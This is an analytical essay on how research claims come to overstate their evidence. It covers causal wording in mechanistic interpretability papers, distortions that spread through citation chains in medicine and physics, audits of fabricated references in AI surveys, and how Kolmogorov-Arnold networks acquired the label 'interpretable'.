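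Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that mechanistic findings are untrustworthy. One of their worked examples is a paper that used ablation and an analysis of a network's weights to describe an algorithm the network had learned. The paper's wording was up to two rungs above its methods, yet several groups have independently replicated its findings. The pilot study recorded whether later work had replicated each result, but the write-up doesn't compare replication rates for claims with and without a gap. That comparison would show better than the 53.5% figure whether strong wording is a warning sign.

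The abstract in the paper's ICML listing is worded less cautiously. It describes "causal language that outruns the evidence" as a recurring failure, but the pilot study counted sentences that a reader could interpret that way.

### Validation is not identification

Even if everyone agreed on what "encodes" means, the results of an experiment on the right rung could still fit more than one explanation. Lin and Liu (2026) address this problem in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, using economics as their model.

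Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. The course may have raised their wages, or more ambitious people may have signed up. The difference in wages measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would otherwise have earned about the same. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold before anyone can infer the cause from the data. Economists are expected to state such assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

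Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification," and mechanistic papers usually report only validation. For example, researchers may find that a circuit reproduces most of a model's performance on a task with the rest of the network's components switched off. That shows the circuit fits the behaviour, but if a different circuit fits equally well, researchers can't tell from the score which one the network uses.

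Common interpretability methods rely on assumptions. Conclusions from patching require that the chosen components include all the routes to the behaviour, that the patch doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant, and that the measured output captures the behaviour of interest. Claims about sparse autoencoder (SAE) features require that the features are the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. If increasing a feature's activation makes the model write about bridges, the feature affects the output, but it may still be an arbitrary mixture of several smaller features.

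The argument is sound however many papers make the mistake. Reviewers could take it too far, because no experiment rules out every alternative and they could always ask for another. Lin and Liu avoid this by asking authors to state and examine their assumptions rather than prove them all.

### An audit of ten papers, then of thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu also tried to show that the problem is widespread. In their first audit, one person coded ten papers chosen to cover four types of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, which kept validation and identification separate, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

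The zero is less damning than it sounds, because a section with that heading is a convention Lin and Liu are proposing to import from another discipline. Earlier papers are unlikely to have one, and authors can state an assumption under another heading. The ten papers were also hand-picked, so the counts don't estimate a rate for the field, as Lin and Liu acknowledge.

In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers but saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Again, they credited none of the papers with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. This result is close to worthless, because abstracts don't list section headings. The coders would probably have recorded few or no such sections even if all 30 papers had spent a full page on those assumptions.

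Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts. Yet a caption states that 0 of 30 papers "contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section", and they describe the absence of such sections as their robust finding. This is a claim about full papers based on abstracts, so it also goes further than its evidence.

The coders also judged whether each paper used a validation score in place of an identification assumption. They found this in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The same objection applies, since a paper counts only if it lacks a separate statement of its assumptions, and that statement could appear later in the paper.

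#### Why agreement between coders matters

The two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 17 of the 30 papers (57%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When another coder recoded the same records, kappa against the earlier codes was 0.08. Kappa was higher for the use of validation scores, at 0.43 between the first two coders and 0.25 in the recoding.

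If two people apply the same rules to the same abstract and reach different answers, another pair of coders could have produced quite different totals, and nobody could say which were correct. This study used human coders, but it has the same weakness as the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues.

Lin and Liu think the disagreement supports their case, because coders would easily recognise assumptions that papers stated clearly. That might be true of coders who had read the full papers, but these coders read only the abstracts. The abstracts could have caused the disagreement by leaving out the relevant material, however clear the papers were. Lin and Liu could also have claimed support if the coders had agreed that assumptions were missing, so it's hard to see what result could have counted against their case.

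### Two papers the audit gets wrong

Lin and Liu use two well-known papers as examples, and their descriptions of both contain errors.

The first is by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the correct answer, "Mary", to a circuit of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Lin and Liu say that the researchers patched 10 heads, but the circuit in the paper has 26, in seven classes.

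Lin and Liu make a more serious error when they say that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with the possibility that other routes in the network do the same job. Wang and colleagues report such routes as one of their most surprising findings. When they switched off all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They named these "Backup Name Mover Heads" and added eight of them to the circuit.

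They then designed a test for anything else they might have missed. Their running example was a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them will see it perform perfectly, so performance alone can't show that the account is complete. The solution is to remove the same parts from both the proposed circuit and the full model. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, and $F$ the average strength of the preference for the right name. The circuit is complete if

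$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K$. In the example, removing the one known circuit leaves nothing of $C$, but the full model carries on with the other, so the difference is large.

There are too many possible sets of heads to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes, and the differences were small. They then searched for the sets that would make their circuit look worst and found differences of up to 3.09, when the full model scored only 3.56. They reported that the circuit failed the hardest tests and mentioned "remaining gaps in our understanding" in their abstract. Lin and Liu coded the paper as having neither a test that could have counted against its claim nor a sensitivity analysis.

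A narrower version of the criticism holds up. Wang and colleagues didn't set out their assumptions in a numbered list, and their 2022 paper doesn't address the problem of patching a single direction within the activations, which is the subject of the later work on parallel pathways that Lin and Liu cite. But the paper did consider parallel pathways, and its test for them was strict enough that its explanation could fail.

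The second paper is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of SAEs by the AI company Anthropic. Lin and Liu say that it studied features in GPT-2 and assumed that each one was indivisible and stood for a single concept. The paper actually studied a one-layer transformer that the researchers had trained themselves, which was far simpler than GPT-2.

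Bricken and colleagues didn't assume that features were indivisible either, and reported that features split as the SAE grows. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, one preferred letters in base64, another preferred digits and a third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. They wrote that they didn't believe their features were completely monosemantic, meaning limited to one concept each. They also took what they called "an agnostic position" on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. They proposed that an ideal set of features exists, but labelled this a conjecture.

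They also intervened on features, as well as looking at which inputs activate them. The model got worse at predicting Arabic text when they switched off a feature for Arabic script, and fixing features at high values changed the model's output to match their interpretations of those features. These interventions support second-rung claims about what the features do, but not the claim that this is the only correct way to divide up the model.

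Both sets of errors make the original papers look less careful than they were. The errors don't weaken the argument that validation is not identification, but they are a good reason for someone else to recode all ten papers from the full texts. Lin and Liu have made this possible by releasing their notes and their reasons for each code.

### The proposed rule

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

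1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract names the strategy for identifying that cause.
3. The main text has a numbered list of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
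5. The authors discuss what remains of the conclusions if key assumptions are false.

They answer three objections to the rule. They tell people who see interpretability as engineering rather than causal science that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They tell those who think it premature that it doesn't impose any particular theory of causation. They give more weight to the worry that authors will paste in a standard list, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions and tests from boilerplate.

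A reviewer looking for the right heading would mark down the 2022 circuit paper, even though it contains a difficult test and an honest report of failure. A paper that lists its assumptions neatly but tests none of them could pass, because authors can meet the fourth requirement by saying what would count against each assumption. The rule would be stronger if it required at least one test.

The checklist from Joshi and colleagues takes less work to follow. Authors write down what they measured, which rung their method reaches, which rung their claim needs, which alternatives they haven't ruled out and where the result applies, for instance "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement". If the claim is too strong, they can run another experiment or use a weaker verb. The checklist would first need a rule for which rung "encodes" belongs on. Neither group reports having tried its proposal on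 new papers, so the proposals' effects on what authors write are unmeasured.

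## How can citation turn a suggestion into an accepted fact?

Authors can word a claim carefully, but they can't control how others repeat it. Suppose a preprint says that a new kind of model "may be easier for clinicians to understand". A later paper cites the preprint for the claim that the model is easier to understand, a survey lists the model under interpretable methods, and a hospital cites the survey when it buys software based on it. Everyone may have acted in good faith, but the hospital now has a reference for a claim that nobody has tested.

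Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from outside machine learning. The best-documented cases are medical, the main study of copied references used physics papers, and the largest statistical study combines many disciplines. This research shows how competent people can turn a suggestion into a fact, but not how often that happens with interpretability claims.

*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* separates errors in a reference's details, such as the wrong year, from errors in describing what the source found. Citation fidelity is how closely a citing sentence matches the finding it cites.

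### Losing a qualifier

In 1980 Porter and Jick published a short letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports that by 2017 more than 600 publications had cited the letter, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned the original context. Other authors used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions in general were safe. The letter may well have been right about hospital patients, but it contained no data on people who took opioids at home.

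A qualifier can also disappear between two papers that share authors. *Micropublications* (2013) gives an example from research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Some researchers believe that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in myositis patients' muscle fibres before other damage appears. A 2007 review said that this build-up "is often stated to precede other abnormalities". Two of its three authors published another review in the same year that left out "is often stated to" and gave no citation. The omission turned a statement about what researchers say, which a reader could check in the literature, into a claim about muscle that takes experiments to check.

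The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose everyone who retells a claim has an 80% chance of keeping its qualifier, works only from the version just before, and never restores a qualifier that has already gone. The chance that the qualifier survives five retellings is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Two-thirds of these citation chains end with a stronger claim than the original, even though each author has only a one-in-five chance of dropping the qualifier.

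Going back to the original slows the loss. Suppose one author in five works from the original paper and the other four work from the latest retelling, all with the same 80% chance of keeping a qualifier they see. If $p_t$ is the chance that retelling number $t$ has the qualifier, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.8 \times (0.2 + 0.8\,p_t).$$

A qualifier is much more likely to survive a chain of citations if some authors check the original paper. If each author has an 80% chance of keeping the qualifier, and 80% of authors work from a retelling while the rest read the original, the chance that it survives five retellings is about 50%. It would be 33% if every author worked from a retelling. With 20% of authors reading the original, the chance never falls below 44%, however long the chain gets.

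### Citing a paper through another paper

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002) used misprints in references to estimate how many authors read the papers they cite. A reference to a physics paper includes its volume, page and year, and two people are unlikely to make the same mistake in those digits by chance. Identical mistakes therefore suggest that someone copied the reference from another paper's list.

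Their main example was a famous paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the first person to make each mistake the benefit of the doubt and assumed that the others had copied. If $D$ is the number of distinct misprints and $T$ is the total, the share of citing authors who did not copy is roughly

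$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23.$$

They also modelled how misprints spread, assuming that each new author either takes the reference from the original or copies it from a paper that already cites it, and occasionally adds a new mistake. The model put the share slightly lower, at 0.17 or 0.22 depending on the calculation. Simkin and Roychowdhury refined the model in a longer paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, and applied it to citations of twelve well-known physics papers. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

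This is an estimate of copying, and someone can read a paper closely and still paste its reference from another bibliography. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they can't rigorously prove that people who copied a reference had not read the paper, but they still call them "non-readers". In their 2002 paper, they count anyone who took the reference from a trusted database as a reader, whether or not that person opened the article. When they compared 88 of the misprints with the citing articles, 16 turned out to be mistakes in the citation database. They also needed famous papers to get enough misprints, and authors are probably most likely to know famous papers second-hand.

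Papers have sometimes cited the number without these caveats. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite Simkin's work as finding that four in five authors had not read their sources in full. The original research didn't measure whether anyone had read a full text. Fang and colleagues were studying how reviewers check citations, so they knew that authors misreport sources.

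#### The telephone effect

Chen and colleagues looked at the content of citations rather than their details. They started with millions of papers from many disciplines and selected sentences that cite a single source as background. A language model compared each sentence with the results and conclusions in the cited paper and scored the similarity of their scientific content from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Authors rarely say which sentence they have in mind, so Chen and colleagues kept the highest score for each citation. This left about 13 million pairs of sentences, most with scores close to 3.5.

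They then tested for what they call a telephone effect, after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. They found about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original and matched in field and year. Only one paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that cites the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 points lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary.

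A difference of 0.06 is very small, 1.5% of a scale that spans four points. The two pairs of sentences that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate high and low fidelity differ by 1.33 points, about 22 times as much. An average difference of 0.06 could come from a few serious distortions among many faithful citations, or from slightly looser paraphrasing in general.

The score also measures similarity, not error. In the example of high fidelity, which scored 4.1, the original study found that playing music and talking to a fetus "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, while the citing paper says that doing so "might prevent" autistic traits. The two sentences score well because their wording and subject are similar, even though the second turns an association into a possible cause. Joshi and colleagues warn about this same step up the causal ladder in mechanistic interpretability.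 A correct one-line summary of a complicated result, on the other hand, could score badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't directly correspond to miscitation.

The intermediary also may not have caused the difference. Authors who cite both papers may be writing a broader discussion, in which they would have paraphrased more loosely anyway, and matching by field and year doesn't rule this out. Later papers also had lower fidelity when the intermediary did. Their authors may have picked up the intermediary's wording, but some findings are hard to summarise, and papers that cite them will tend to have lower fidelity.

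*Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper through an intermediary but cite only the original. Chen and colleagues would have counted them as working directly from the original. If there are many such authors, the true effect of relying on an intermediary is larger than 0.06.

Studies in which people read the citations give a better idea of how often authors get a source wrong. Chen and colleagues mention one by Cobb and colleagues, who examined 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals. About 19% of the claims left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the source entirely. That happens to be close to the 20% loss in the illustration above, but only some of these errors were missing qualifiers.

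### Leaving out the papers that disagree

A claim can spread through accurate citations alone if authors don't cite the evidence against it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied this for the claim about muscle and β amyloid. He searched the biomedical database PubMed for every English-language paper with a statement on whether β amyloid and two related molecules are abnormally present in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers, with 675 citations between them on this point, and recorded whether each citation supported the claim, criticised it or was neutral.

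Ten of the central papers in his analysis contained data. Four supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none counted how many muscle fibres were affected. The data in the other six weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

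Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive papers. That is an average of about 50 citations per supportive paper and two per critical one. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, a systematic failure to cite papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the imbalance, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

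Citation bias can be unintentional. Greenberg points out that negative results don't get repeated because researchers have little more to write about something they didn't find. Memory can also be selective. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher describes regularly citing three twin studies of children's language problems but leaving out a fourth, with very different results, for a year or two. The researcher knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with its authors, but noticed the omission only when writing a review.

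A second medical case is similar. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lung. Authors who favour the operation often cite one another, but the network contains only two citations of an article that questioned whether it works. The review takes the sceptics' side and calls the pattern a "feeding frenzy", so its description isn't neutral, but the two citations are easy to check.

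#### Amplification

Amplification is growth in the number of papers that assert a claim without new data on it. It happens when authors cite reviews, or other papers with no data on the claim, instead of the experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, compared with 21 critical citations.

Greenberg also counted citation paths, chains of citations leading from one paper to another. Supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 critical ones. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because paths multiply when papers cite several others that also cite each other. If every paper cited two papers from the year before, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ten-step paths back from a single paper. The ratio of supportive to critical citations, about thirty to one, is a fairer measure of the imbalance.

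Paths are more useful for finding the papers everyone depends on. Four reviews by the same research group lay on 95% of all the paths, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. One of the reviews alone lay on 63%. None of the four contained original data. An author who started from any of them would have learned about the supportive experiments but probably not the others.

#### Invention

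Greenberg's third term, *invention*, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation, including citing a hypothesis as though it were a finding. For example, one paper stated that β amyloid deposits precede other damage to the muscle, but the paper it cited had said only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Greenberg found 27 papers that stated this idea about timing as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Of the 37 citations they gave to support it, nine led to papers that contained no statement about timing.

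Authors can also cite a real result as support for nearly the opposite claim. One study found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited the study in support of the claim, and one said that others had "confirmed" it. Some authors also cited short conference abstracts in a way that made them look like full, peer-reviewed papers. Readers of machine learning papers may likewise not notice that a reference is to a preprint or a workshop paper.

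#### What the network can't establish

Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally, and a true claim could have the same citation history. He chose a single claim in his own specialty, so his percentages don't estimate how common the problem is. Classifying a sentence as supportive or critical takes judgement, and a second person checked only 17% of the papers, though these included every paper with original data.

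He also ran a simulation in which every paper that made the claim cited the evidence against it. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network, a status that a standard algorithm assigns from the pattern of citations. But giving a paper many more citations will usually have that effect. The simulation shows that the literature would have looked balanced if authors had cited both sides, which is a reason to distrust its apparent consensus, but not that the two sides had equally good evidence.

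Later accounts have described Greenberg's own paper inaccurately. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, said its subject was the muscles of Alzheimer's patients. *Distortions in Scientific Literature* (Dong, Huang and Zhou, 2018), which replicated the analysis, called it a network of 302 papers on Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 302 papers on amyloid and inclusion body myositis, but only 242 discussed the relevant molecules. The blog also reported that 94% of citations went to the four supportive papers, without saying that this was a share of citations to the ten papers with data. As a share of all 675 citations, it would be about 30%.

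None of this affects Greenberg's conclusions, and nobody stood to gain from it. Most people who have heard of β amyloid know it from Alzheimer's disease, so a hurried reader is likely to remember Alzheimer's.

### Why ten surveys can't confirm one paper

When a claim is repeated often enough, readers may take the number of papers that state it as evidence for it. Whether that is justified depends on how the authors came to state it.

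Suppose an experiment is four times as likely to give a positive result if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds should move to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, after one positive result. If ten teams run the experiment independently and all get positive results, the odds become $4^{10}$ to 1, or more than a million to one.

Now suppose that one team runs the experiment and ten surveys cite it. The survey authors worked from the paper, so they would have written the same sentence whether the claim was true or false. For each survey,

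$$\frac{P(\text{survey repeats the claim} \mid \text{paper, claim true})}{P(\text{survey repeats the claim} \mid \text{paper, claim false})} = 1.$$

Multiplying the odds by 1 ten times leaves them at 4 to 1. If the original paper called its model interpretable without reporting a test, that paper barely changes the odds, and a reader should be about as undecided after reading ten surveys as before reading the first.

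A survey adds evidence if its authors did something that could have exposed a false claim, such as rerunning the code or searching systematically for contrary results and reporting what they found. They would then have been more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, so the ratio is above 1. The number of surveys still matters less than what their authors checked.

Papers that report data can also be less independent than they appear. Four experimental papers supported the β amyloid claim, but they came from one laboratory, and two of them probably shared most of their data. A reader who counted them as four independent confirmations would have overstated the evidence.

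Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of what they know themselves. This can be sensible for each person. An author who needs one background sentence on a muscle protein has good reason to trust a review by specialists. But readers then see another paper that appears to agree with the review, when its author repeated the claim without checking it.

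### Surveys and AI-written summaries

Surveys can turn a suggestion into an accepted fact in machine learning, as reviews do in medicine, because newcomers read them instead of the original papers. Qualifiers are also hard to keep in a survey. A table comparing forty methods may have a column headed "interpretable", with room for a tick but not for "in one test, with students, on short rule lists".

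In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) examined 50 surveys on large language models and generative AI, which contain about 186 references each. Spending an hour on each reference would take a survey author more than a month of full-time work, before any writing.

Reviewers are unlikely to catch what the authors miss. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewed papers and had published at a leading conference on AI or human-computer interaction. They considered background citations less important than citations for methods or comparisons, and said they checked them less thoroughly. A paper that calls someone else's model interpretable in passing will usually do so in a background citation. Only 3–4% of those invited completed the survey, and they may care more about citations than most reviewers do, so typical reviewers could be checking even less.

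#### Language models as readers of citations

A language model that summarises research can lose qualifiers just as a person can. Suppose a study found that twelve radiologists predicted one model's outputs better when they saw its explanations. A summary that says "the method helps doctors understand AI" extends the finding to other doctors, other models and a broader kind of understanding. Language models can produce thousands of these retellings. Checking for this requires comparing the scope of each claim with the source, because a summary's conclusion can be too broad even when every individual fact is right.

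Language models also react to citations in ways that have little to do with the evidence. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested how adding a citation to a statement affects seven models. Overall, the models made more factual errors when a statement had a citation, whether real or fabricated. The largest effect came from attaching a fabricated citation to a true statement, which increased how often the models denied it by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The prestige of the cited journal or conference made no difference.

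The study attributes this to pressure from authority, but a model that rejects a true statement with a fake reference may be treating the reference more as a warning sign than as an authority. Results were also mixed for false statements, where a citation made errors less common in the Llama, Claude and GPT models but more common in Phi-4 and the Gemma models. The experiment tested judgments of single statements, so it doesn't measure how often AI-written summaries overgeneralise. It does give a reason to check such summaries against the papers they cite, because a reference can change a model's answer even when the facts are the same.

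#### An audit that corrected itself

Some AI-written text also contains references to papers that don't exist. In January 2026 İlter published an audit of the 50 surveys and reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced to any publication. Ten months later, after a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter withdrew it and published a new audit of the same surveys.

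Most of the untraceable citations came from mistakes in the audit software, which had read the references from PDF files. PDF text often loses the space between a reference's identifier and the words that follow. The software treated the combined string as the identifier, failed to find it, and recorded the reference as invented. It also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. When İlter properly checked the 939 citations it had flagged, none was a fabricated reference. Of those citations, 652 led to the cited work, and another 208 were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

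For the new audit, İlter read the references from the surveys' source files and examined 326 doubtful cases by hand with help from an AI assistant. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated, or 0.14%, which is less than a hundredth of the original figure. Eleven of the 13 were in two surveys. No one else independently checked the verdicts, but even if the four unresolved cases were all fabricated, the rate would rise to 0.19%.

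Nine of the 13 mixed real and invented details, such as a real system's name with the wrong authors and an altered title. Nobody knows yet whether later authors copy these references. İlter suggests that their odd combinations of details would make copying easy to trace, much as repeated misprints did for Simkin and Roychowdhury.

People may keep repeating the withdrawn 17%, since corrections don't always reach those who repeat a claim. Fang and colleagues give the example of "affordance", a term the psychologist James Gibson introduced for what an environment allows someone to do. Critics argue that Donald Norman, who popularized the term among designers, changed its meaning. Norman later published a correction, but other authors kept repeating the earlier version.

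İlter's audit is the most direct evidence here about machine learning surveys, but it covers only whether the cited papers exist. A survey with no fabricated references could still misreport the findings of every paper it cites. Lin and Liu, for instance, cited two real and well-known interpretability papers and got basic facts about both wrong. To find errors like these, someone has to follow one claim through every paper that repeats it, as Greenberg did. This could be done with the label "interpretable" for a single architecture.

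## How did one architecture come to be known as interpretable?

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single number. The label "interpretable" is easy to trace for KANs because the current wave of papers on them began with one preprint in April 2024. The papers below illustrate how a label can spread, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens, even among papers on KANs.

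### Curves instead of weights

In an ordinary network of the kind researchers call a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by a number. Each node adds up what arrives and puts the total through a fixed function. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned function of one variable, and the node only adds. If $x_i$ is the value at node $i$ in one layer, the value at node $j$ in the next layer is

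$$x'_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i).$$

Each $\phi_{j,i}$ is mainly a spline, a smooth curve made by joining short polynomial pieces. Training adjusts the pieces, and a curve with more pieces can take a more complicated shape.

The benefit for a reader is that anyone can plot a function of one variable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, the April preprint, give the example of a network that learns

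$$f(x,y) = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$$

from data. It starts with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves. A training penalty on unnecessary connections leaves four of the hidden nodes idle, and the software removes them. Three curves remain: a sine wave for $x$, a parabola for $y$, and an exponential that takes their sum to the output. A user who recognises these shapes can replace each one with its formula, retrain the few remaining constants and get the right answer.

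The plotted curves are the model itself, so there is no need to check that they represent it faithfully. But removing nodes or replacing curves with formulas produces a new model, whose predictions need to be checked against the original's.

KANs are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a KAN will be readable, because the one-variable functions may be jagged or even fractal. Machine learning researchers had mostly dismissed it as useless in practice for that reason. The theorem also covers only networks with two layers of curves. Liu and colleagues use more layers, and they expect most functions in science to be smooth and to have simple parts.

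### What the preprint showed

Liu and colleagues claim that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability "on small-scale AI + Science tasks", and that KANs "can be intuitively visualized and can easily interact with human users". They conclude by advising readers to try KANs if interpretability or accuracy matters and slow training doesn't, "at least for small-scale AI + Science problems". They revised the preprint after its first release, so people who cited it in 2024 may have read slightly different wording.

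#### Knots

Their mathematical example concerns knots, which mathematicians describe with numbers called invariants that stay the same however the knot is deformed. Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. They worked out which inputs mattered most, and this led mathematicians to a new theorem.

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on the same problem with only one hidden node and 31 curves. It predicted the signature correctly for 81.6% of test knots, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's much larger network. Their plot fades curves that have little effect, and three inputs stood out in it. DeepMind had identified the same three but ranked a different one first. Liu and colleagues checked the ranking by testing each input separately. The KAN's top input gave 65.0% accuracy, and DeepMind's gave 43.8%. This is good evidence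 that the plot had picked out an informative input.

Getting a readable formula was harder. The mathematicians' formula is

$$\frac{\lambda \mu_r}{\mu_r^2 + \mu_i^2},$$

where $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ are the three inputs, and its accuracy is 83.1%. The most accurate KAN formula scored 84.0%, but it nests sines, tangents and exponentials inside one another, and few people would call it readable. Liu and colleagues obtained something close to the mathematicians' formula only by assuming that the answer was one polynomial divided by another.

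"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" acknowledges the limits of this work. When KANs were used to search for relations among all 18 invariants, they found three that mathematicians already knew, one of them true by definition. The paper also reports that another laboratory later reached 80% accuracy on the signature problem with an MLP of just 60 parameters, compared with about 200 for the KAN. Much of a KAN's readability comes from its small size, which an MLP could match on this problem.

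#### Trapped electrons

The physics example is Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps the waves that describe its electrons. In some simulated materials, a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped waves from those that spread. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to find this boundary in three models for which physicists already knew its formula.

For one model, the true boundary is $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$, where $E$ is energy and the other letters are settings of the model. The KAN produced a formula with seven terms that classified about 99% of cases correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user could cross out the small terms and round the rest to get close to the truth. Keeping the three terms with the largest coefficients and dividing by the first coefficient gives

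$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 = 0.$$

The form is right, but the constant is about 30% too large. A physicist who didn't know the answer would have no reason to round 2.59 down to 2.

In the hardest of the three models, the automatically generated formula was again a tangle of nested functions. Getting a simpler formula required guessing the shapes of several curves by hand, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to between 95% and 97%, depending on the guess.

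"Alice", a hypothetical PhD student, makes these guesses. Liu and colleagues made all of her choices themselves, and they knew the correct formulas.

Both examples are still better evidence than a few attractive plots, because a KAN could have failed to recover a known result. They show that experts can extract the important inputs, and sometimes an approximate formula, from a small KAN when the problem has a simple answer. But the claim that KANs interact easily with human users is untested, because the only user was hypothetical.

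### The second paper sets a limit

In August 2024, Liu and an overlapping team published *KAN 2.0*, which describes the first paper's definition of interpretability as "somewhat narrow" because it consisted almost entirely of extracting formulas. A chemist or biologist may have no neat formula to find, but could still learn which inputs matter or which act independently.

They also point out that even a tiny KAN can be hard to read. A KAN that multiplies two numbers may do it through the identity

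$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Every curve in this network is a straight line or a parabola, but the team admits that what the network does is "far from obvious". They added nodes that multiply their inputs directly, which solves the problem in this case.

Even if each curve in a KAN is simple, the way the curves combine gets harder for a reader to follow as the network grows. The team concludes that a KAN "may only remain interpretable when the network scale is relatively small". They don't say how small, and they present the conclusion as a judgement rather than an experimental result.

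Two of their examples suggest that reading a KAN also depends on what the reader already knows. In the first, a KAN learned the energy of a particle moving close to the speed of light. The software suggests formulas for each curve, and for one curve it ranked $x^{1/2}$ slightly above the correct answer, $x^{-1/2}$. A physicist would reject $x^{1/2}$ because the energy has to grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light. Someone studying an unfamiliar system would probably have chosen the wrong formula because it fit better.

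In the second example, prior knowledge made the result worse. The team wanted to predict a force inside a stretched material and gave the KAN a textbook approximation as its starting point. Training kept the approximation and added a few small corrections, most of them wrong. A KAN that started from scratch found almost exactly the right formula.

### Where the label went next

#### A medical model

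The same month, Hassan (2024), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (Bayesian-KANs)*, combined KANs with Bayesian statistics. Training gives each parameter a range of likely values instead of a single one, so the uncertainty of the model's predictions can be estimated. Hassan cites the preprint for the claim, stated without any limit on size, that KANs allow "efficient and interpretable approximations". But Hassan also writes in the introduction that KANs lack a framework to explain their decisions, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

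Hassan tested the model on medical records from 768 people for diabetes and 303 for heart disease. It was right 80.1% of the time for diabetes and 85.7% for heart disease, a few points better than logistic regression, a simple and fairly readable method. Hassan lists interpretability as an evaluation metric but doesn't score it. The evidence for it is that the model ranked glucose and body mass index as the most influential inputs for diabetes, as a doctor would expect, but an opaque network could produce the same ranking. Hassan also reports that the model was more interpretable than conventional KANs in these tests, but neither results table includes a conventional KAN.

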